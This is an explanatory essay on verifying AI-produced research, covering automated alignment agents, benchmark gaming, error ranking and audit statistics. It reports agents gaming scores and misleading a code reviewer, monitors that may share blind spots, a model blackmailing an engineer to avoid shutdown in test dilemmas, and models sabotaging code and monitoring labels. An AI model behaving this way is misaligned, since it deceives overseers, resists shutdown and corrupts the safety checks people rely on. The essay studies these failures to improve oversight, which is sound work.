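Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to practical alignment work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct one fault at a time in a small model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. An agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, get a score, and repeat the process for up to 48 hours.

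The set-up included several of the precautions that worked in other experiments. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program computed the scores. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing a result. A method also had to improve three to five benchmarks together, because the score was a geometric mean. For three benchmarks it is:

(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

Here each c is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes on one benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

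The best methods reduced all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool. The Petri results are the most convincing because the team had not used them to choose the methods.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

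Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and improve it. On three of the seven faults, no human method both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had independent random errors, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard errors too high. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the large difference on deception, but it could matter where the scores were close.

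AI monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. None of the flagged methods became a final result. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors noticed. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as both researcher and monitor, so both may miss the same problems.

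In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit was an independent check in the main experiment but not in this test, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself.

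These experiments are good evidence that agents can fix faults that someone has already defined and learned to measure. Faults that nobody has thought of have no benchmark for agents to optimise. Even for the measured faults, the scores are proxies, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Designing the benchmark therefore becomes the harder part of the work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research for this reason. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, hopes automating the measurable tasks will free people to spend more time on benchmark design. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents will eventually design the measures too. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that uses it.

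### A better score without a safer model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how a proxy can stop working. It uses fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

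Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system declined the unethical option reduced the rate to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on such dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. For example, suppose 20% of models have a serious fault, and a test detects 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. A model that passes then has a 5% chance of having the fault. If training on similar cases lowers the detection rate to 15% but leaves the fault in place, that chance rises to about 18%.

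Kutasov and colleagues got better results by writing conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI system gives thoughtful advice, and training on those instead. In the test, the AI system itself has to act. This training matched the improvement from the larger set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better in an older version of the audit. Because the training cases were so different from the test cases, the good test score was better evidence of a general change.

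The same score can therefore mean different things for different models. Leike says the rate of misbehaviour in these dilemmas has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gives this as an example of how well simple remedies work. But Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also scored zero, in situations very different from the test. Sonnet 4.5 was still much more aligned than its predecessor in the audits that Leike cites, so the progress was real, but its score of zero exaggerated it.

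### Which errors to worry about

A research failure is more serious if it makes a model look safer than it is, if later work is unlikely to expose it, or if people can't undo the decision that depends on it. The table applies these criteria to failures from all kinds of AI-produced research, starting with the most serious.

| Failure | Makes a model look safer? | Would later work expose it? | Can people undo the decision? |
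|---|---|---|---|
| A safety assessment rests on one false assumption | Yes, if the studies favour safety | Not if later studies share the assumption | Often not, if the assessment leads to a release |
| Developers train a model on cases like those in a safety test | Yes | Only a different kind of test would | Before release, by retraining |
| The model can tell that it is being tested | Usually | Only if someone removes the clue | Before release, by repeating the test |
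| Scoring code counts missing results as safe | Yes | Yes, if someone writes new code | Before release |
| Researchers report the luckiest of many safety methods | Yes, usually by a little | Yes, a fresh test would | Usually, by choosing another method |
| A figure has swapped labels or old data | It could go either way | Yes, if someone traces a number | Usually |
| A mathematical proof is false | Rarely relevant | Often, though it may take years | Yes, by withdrawing the paper |
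| A check raises a false alarm about a model | No, it looks more dangerous | Usually, because people investigate | Yes, at the cost of a delay |

This ranking is a judgement, and the details of a case can change it. A false proof would move up the list if a company relied on it to show that a safeguard cannot fail. Test gaming by a coding agent, such as writing special cases for the test inputs, is mostly a nuisance in ordinary software, but it becomes serious if the software is a monitor meant to detect a misbehaving model.

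The direction of an error matters even when the mistake in the code is the same. Suppose a study collects 1,000 replies from a model, 50 of them harmful, and an AI judge labels all but 20 of the harmful ones, which it refuses to discuss. If the program treats a missing label as "harmless", the study reports a harm rate of 3% instead of 5%, and nobody has a reason to look further. If the judge had instead refused to label 200 harmless replies and the program treated missing labels as "harmful", the rate would jump to 25%, and somebody would probably read those replies and find the bug the same day.

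An error that makes a model look worse can still do lasting damage. If a bug makes a good safety method look useless, researchers may abandon it permanently. They would then be without a useful tool, though the error wouldn't give them false confidence in a dangerous model.

Later work, like a repeated experiment, will not expose an error if it shares the error's cause. A thousand more audits by the same agent would not correct a false assumption that the agent makes in all of them. The false assumption therefore ranks above the scoring bug, although the bug may distort a single result more.

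The answer to the last question depends on how a company uses the result. A research team can discard a training method after a week. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or undo harm the model has already done. The experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues mostly involved small models, and mistakes in them were easy to correct. The same mistakes would be much more serious in an assessment used to decide whether to release a powerful model or let it take over the next round of safety research.

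This ranking assumes that errors are honest mistakes. A model that sabotages research could aim for the errors at the top of the list. In case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026, some models sabotaged code and monitoring labels.

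## How to spend limited checking time

Even a researcher who knows which failures would do the most harm can't check for all of them. AI saves time on producing results, but checking them uses up some of that time. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research.

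More output from the early stages of research means more work in the later ones. In the survey reported in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey used online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users.

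Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. The messages don't show what the scientists checked outside ChatGPT.

### Start from the conclusion

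The first step is to write the conclusion in one sentence and list the claims that support it. The second is to ask, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false.

Suppose a conclusion needs claim A, and also needs either B or C. A has a 10% chance of being wrong, B and C each have a 20% chance, and the errors are independent. The chance that the conclusion fails is:

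1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 13.6%

Confirming A reduces the risk to 4%, while confirming B reduces it only to 10%. A is therefore the better claim to check, even though it is the least doubtful of the three.

When the conclusion depends on every claim, it makes sense to start with the checks that find the most faults per hour. Suppose one check takes an hour and finds a fault in 20% of papers, and another takes six hours and finds a fault in 30%. If you send a paper back at the first fault, doing the short check first takes 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8 hours on average. Doing the long check first takes 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 hours.

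The weak step is harder to find in an AI-written proof. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that human authors usually leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. An AI system can remove these traces in polishing the text, so the reader has to work out what makes the problem hard and find where the proof deals with it. For long machine-made proofs in physics, *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) recommends isolating manageable pieces and rederiving them by more familiar methods.

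### Write down the answer you expect

Before opening the results, it helps to write down the direction and rough size of the effect you expect, and a value that would make you suspicious. For a small change to a training method, the note might be "I expect a gain of 0 to 2 points, and above 5 I'll look for leaked test data." Without the note, a gain of 9 points can seem natural within a minute of seeing it, especially if the AI system has explained it.

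*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that search programs for security flaws, summarises earlier research on how people use automated advice. People rely on the advice less when they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can make people rely on the advice more, but explanations help when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone.

The note should also list the checks you will do whatever the result is. If you look for bugs only when the score disappoints you, the bugs that remain will be ones that make your method look better than it is.

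Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, even against other evidence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first two, students answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

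Across the experiments, people who never learned the right answers adopted the position of a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% for the wrong assistant and 67% for the right one. But even with this feedback, 61% of the students in the first experiment whose assistant had just been wrong four times in a row accepted its fifth answer.

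The student had been especially unsure about that fifth question. The assistant was also trying to persuade, and students scored no better than guessing across all the questions. A specialist reading a paper in their own field is in a much stronger position. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and automation bias was also much weaker in the other studies that did so. But AI makes it easy for researchers to produce work outside their own field, where their position is closer to the students'.

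The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A checking form should therefore make "wrong" as quick to enter as "right".

### Random audits

When a conclusion rests on only six claims, you can check them all. With hundreds of citations, labels or papers, you can check a random sample and use it to estimate how many of the rest are wrong. A random-number generator should pick the sample, because people tend to pick short or familiar items.

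If a share *e* of the items contain an error, the chance that 30 randomly chosen items contain none is (1 − e)³⁰. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Finding no errors in 30 items still allows an error rate of up to about 10%, which would be about 70 of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's collection. When no errors are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, so it takes about 60 items to lower it to 5% and 300 to lower it to 1%. One error among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

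This calculation assumes the auditor notices every error in the sample. Bianchi's AI checker found only 60% of planted errors. An auditor with the same detection rate could rule out only error rates above about 16%, or 114 of the 722 papers.

Auditing 30 whole research papers at 20 hours each would take 600 hours, but a checker would still learn more about OpenAI's collection that way than from the withdrawals and repairs of the first four days. For a single paper, it makes sense to sample small items, such as table entries and references. If one is wrong, it helps to look for the cause before moving on, because the same script or misunderstanding has probably affected items outside the sample.

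### Planted errors

To find out how many errors a reviewer misses, someone else can put known errors into a copy of the work. Suppose they plant 20, and the reviewers find 14 of these along with 21 real ones. The detection rate is 14/20, or 70%. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 21 are 70% of the real total:

21 / 0.7 = 30 real errors, so about 9 remain

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 14 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between 3 and 25 real errors undetected. It matters just as much that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewers find only half of the real errors, 21 remain.

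Changed digits and flipped signs are easy to plant but may be too easy to find. It is better to plant mistakes that the same AI system made in earlier drafts. Whoever plants the mistakes needs a complete list of them, and the copy that contains them should never become the version that people edit.

Planting errors also gives reviewers the feedback that made such a difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In most research, nobody finds out for months whether a check worked. A reviewer who learns the same afternoon that she missed six planted errors, four of them in the data-loading code, knows to read that code more slowly.

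Two reviewers who work separately can make a similar estimate without planting anything. Suppose one finds 15 errors, the other finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 15, or 40%. If the second reviewer's 12 errors are also 40% of the total, there are 30 errors. Together they found 21, so again about 9 remain. When both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error, as AI models often do, their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

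### Whether a machine's approval is enough

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that machine checking cannot do what matters most. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The process depends on limited human attention, while another manuscript now costs almost nothing to produce. They conclude that releases on this scale will exhaust the readers who could tell the good papers from the bad.

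They give three reasons why a Lean proof doesn't solve this. The first concerns definitions. Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2 for a solid with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A cube satisfies it (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside does not (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). Euler had no precise definition that excluded such solids, and mathematicians took about a century to find one. An AI system that writes its own definitions could get them wrong in similar ways.

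The second reason is that somebody has to check the checker, then the compiler that built it, and so on. As more proofs rely on shared libraries, one unnoticed flaw could undermine many of them. Third, even a perfect formal proof is of little use if nobody can read it. People learn only whether the result was verified, whereas a proof they understand gives them methods for other problems.

DeMillo and Lipton therefore challenge AI developers to choose one result and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts. Someone would have to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience.

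Their point about definitions is sound, and the 38 or so OpenAI theorems whose Lean code omits the main result support it. Their account of the checkers is weaker. They blame the false Collatz proof on blind spots that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared, but the two programs had unrelated bugs. They also credit Tao with a post on Lean's reliability that Hales wrote for Tao's blog. They predict that formal provers will never fully accept a truly interesting theorem, but Lean had already accepted Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. The classification project also exposed errors in papers that had been through the social process.

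Checking the proof checker itself has also become less pressing. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people turned to his formally verified checker, con-leche, to test it. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, takes a milder position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians learn by doubting. His example, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. You see why the claim is true when you try and fail to picture a line that meets the circle in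 three, and you miss this if you only receive a certificate.

Other mathematicians answer that machine checking leaves them more time to think about what a proof means. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes papers of more than 100 pages whose five or six nearly separate parts must fit together at the end. He and his co-authors have AI formalise results as they go and treat them as "checkpoints", which lets them take bigger risks with the rest. He learned enough Lean in about ten hours of classes to confirm that the formal versions of his papers were right. But he already knew what each theorem was supposed to say because he had written the papers, so someone new to one of OpenAI's manuscripts would need longer.

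Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). He argues that writing formal proofs by hand is a way of understanding mathematics, because it forces the writer to rethink the definitions and each argument's structure. That benefit mostly disappears if an AI system writes the proofs, so his argument partly supports DeMillo and Lipton's.

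Tao thinks automatic filters could save scarce expert attention by screening out papers with inadequate verification or incoherent writing, but that they can't replace human referees. He would not publish a result if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

The defenders of machine checking have the better argument about whether a theorem is true, because Lean is faster than a person reading 60 pages line by line and misses fewer errors. DeMillo and Lipton are right that checking a proof by machine doesn't amount to understanding it. So someone with few hours is probably better off letting the computer check the steps and using the time to read the statement and work out why it should hold.

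### A routine for one small paper

Suppose an AI agent has helped write a ten-page paper on when to stop training a model. Its rule is to measure accuracy on the validation set at regular intervals and stop the first time the best accuracy so far rises by less than a threshold δ. The paper contains a theorem that the rule always stops training for any choice of δ, a program that applies the rule, and an experiment. The conclusion is that the rule cuts training time by 30% without reducing accuracy.

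This conclusion depends on the program and the experiment. The theorem matters less, because a programmer could simply set a maximum number of steps. Most of the time therefore goes to the experiment. The hours are rough estimates for one person who knows the field and has AI tools:

| Order | Check | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the claims behind the conclusion and write down the expected results | 1 |
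| 2 | Read the theorem's statement and try extreme cases | 0.5 |
| 3 | Trace the 30% and the accuracy scores back to the run log | 1 |
| 4 | Check how the data was split, which scores the rule uses, and the scoring function | 1.5 |
| 5 | Test the program on new inputs and against a simple second version | 1.5 |
| 6 | Repeat the experiment with new seeds and a new data split | 2 |
| 7 | Have a second model try to refute the theorem and the conclusion | 1 |
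| 8 | Have an AI system prove the theorem in Lean, then read the formal statement | 1.5 |
| 9 | Audit 30 random numbers and references from the rest of the paper | 2 |
| 10 | Explain the whole result to a colleague and answer questions | 1 |
| | Total | 13 |

In the first hour, the checker might write "10% to 50% less time, and accuracy within one point either way". If the paper then reports a 4-point gain in accuracy, the fourth check becomes urgent.

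The second check reveals a mistake almost at once. With δ = 0, the rule stops only when the best accuracy so far rises by less than zero. The best accuracy can never fall, so the rule never stops. The theorem therefore requires δ > 0. The proof is then short, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If δ is 1 point, the best accuracy can rise by 1 point or more at most 100 times.

The fourth check is mainly about whether the rule uses validation scores or test scores. If the program passes it test scores by mistake, the test set has helped to choose the stopping point. For the fifth check, the checker can enter accuracies of 70, 75, 77 and 77.5 with δ set to 1. The program should stop at 77.5.

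The two hours for the repeat don't include computing time. If a full training run takes 20 minutes and the rule shortens it to 14, ten runs of each take just under six hours and can be done overnight. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points and the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, a measured difference of zero would still be consistent with a true loss of about 1 point. The paper should then claim a loss of "at most about a point" instead of no loss.

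If a check shows that a claim behind the conclusion is false, the paper should go back to its author before anyone spends time on the later checks. If the theorem were the main result, the seventh and eighth checks would come straight after the second. All the checks together take 13 hours, which is nearly as much time as the scientists in the survey said AI saves them in two weeks. Someone with only four hours should do the first four checks and tell readers that nobody has repeated the experiment.
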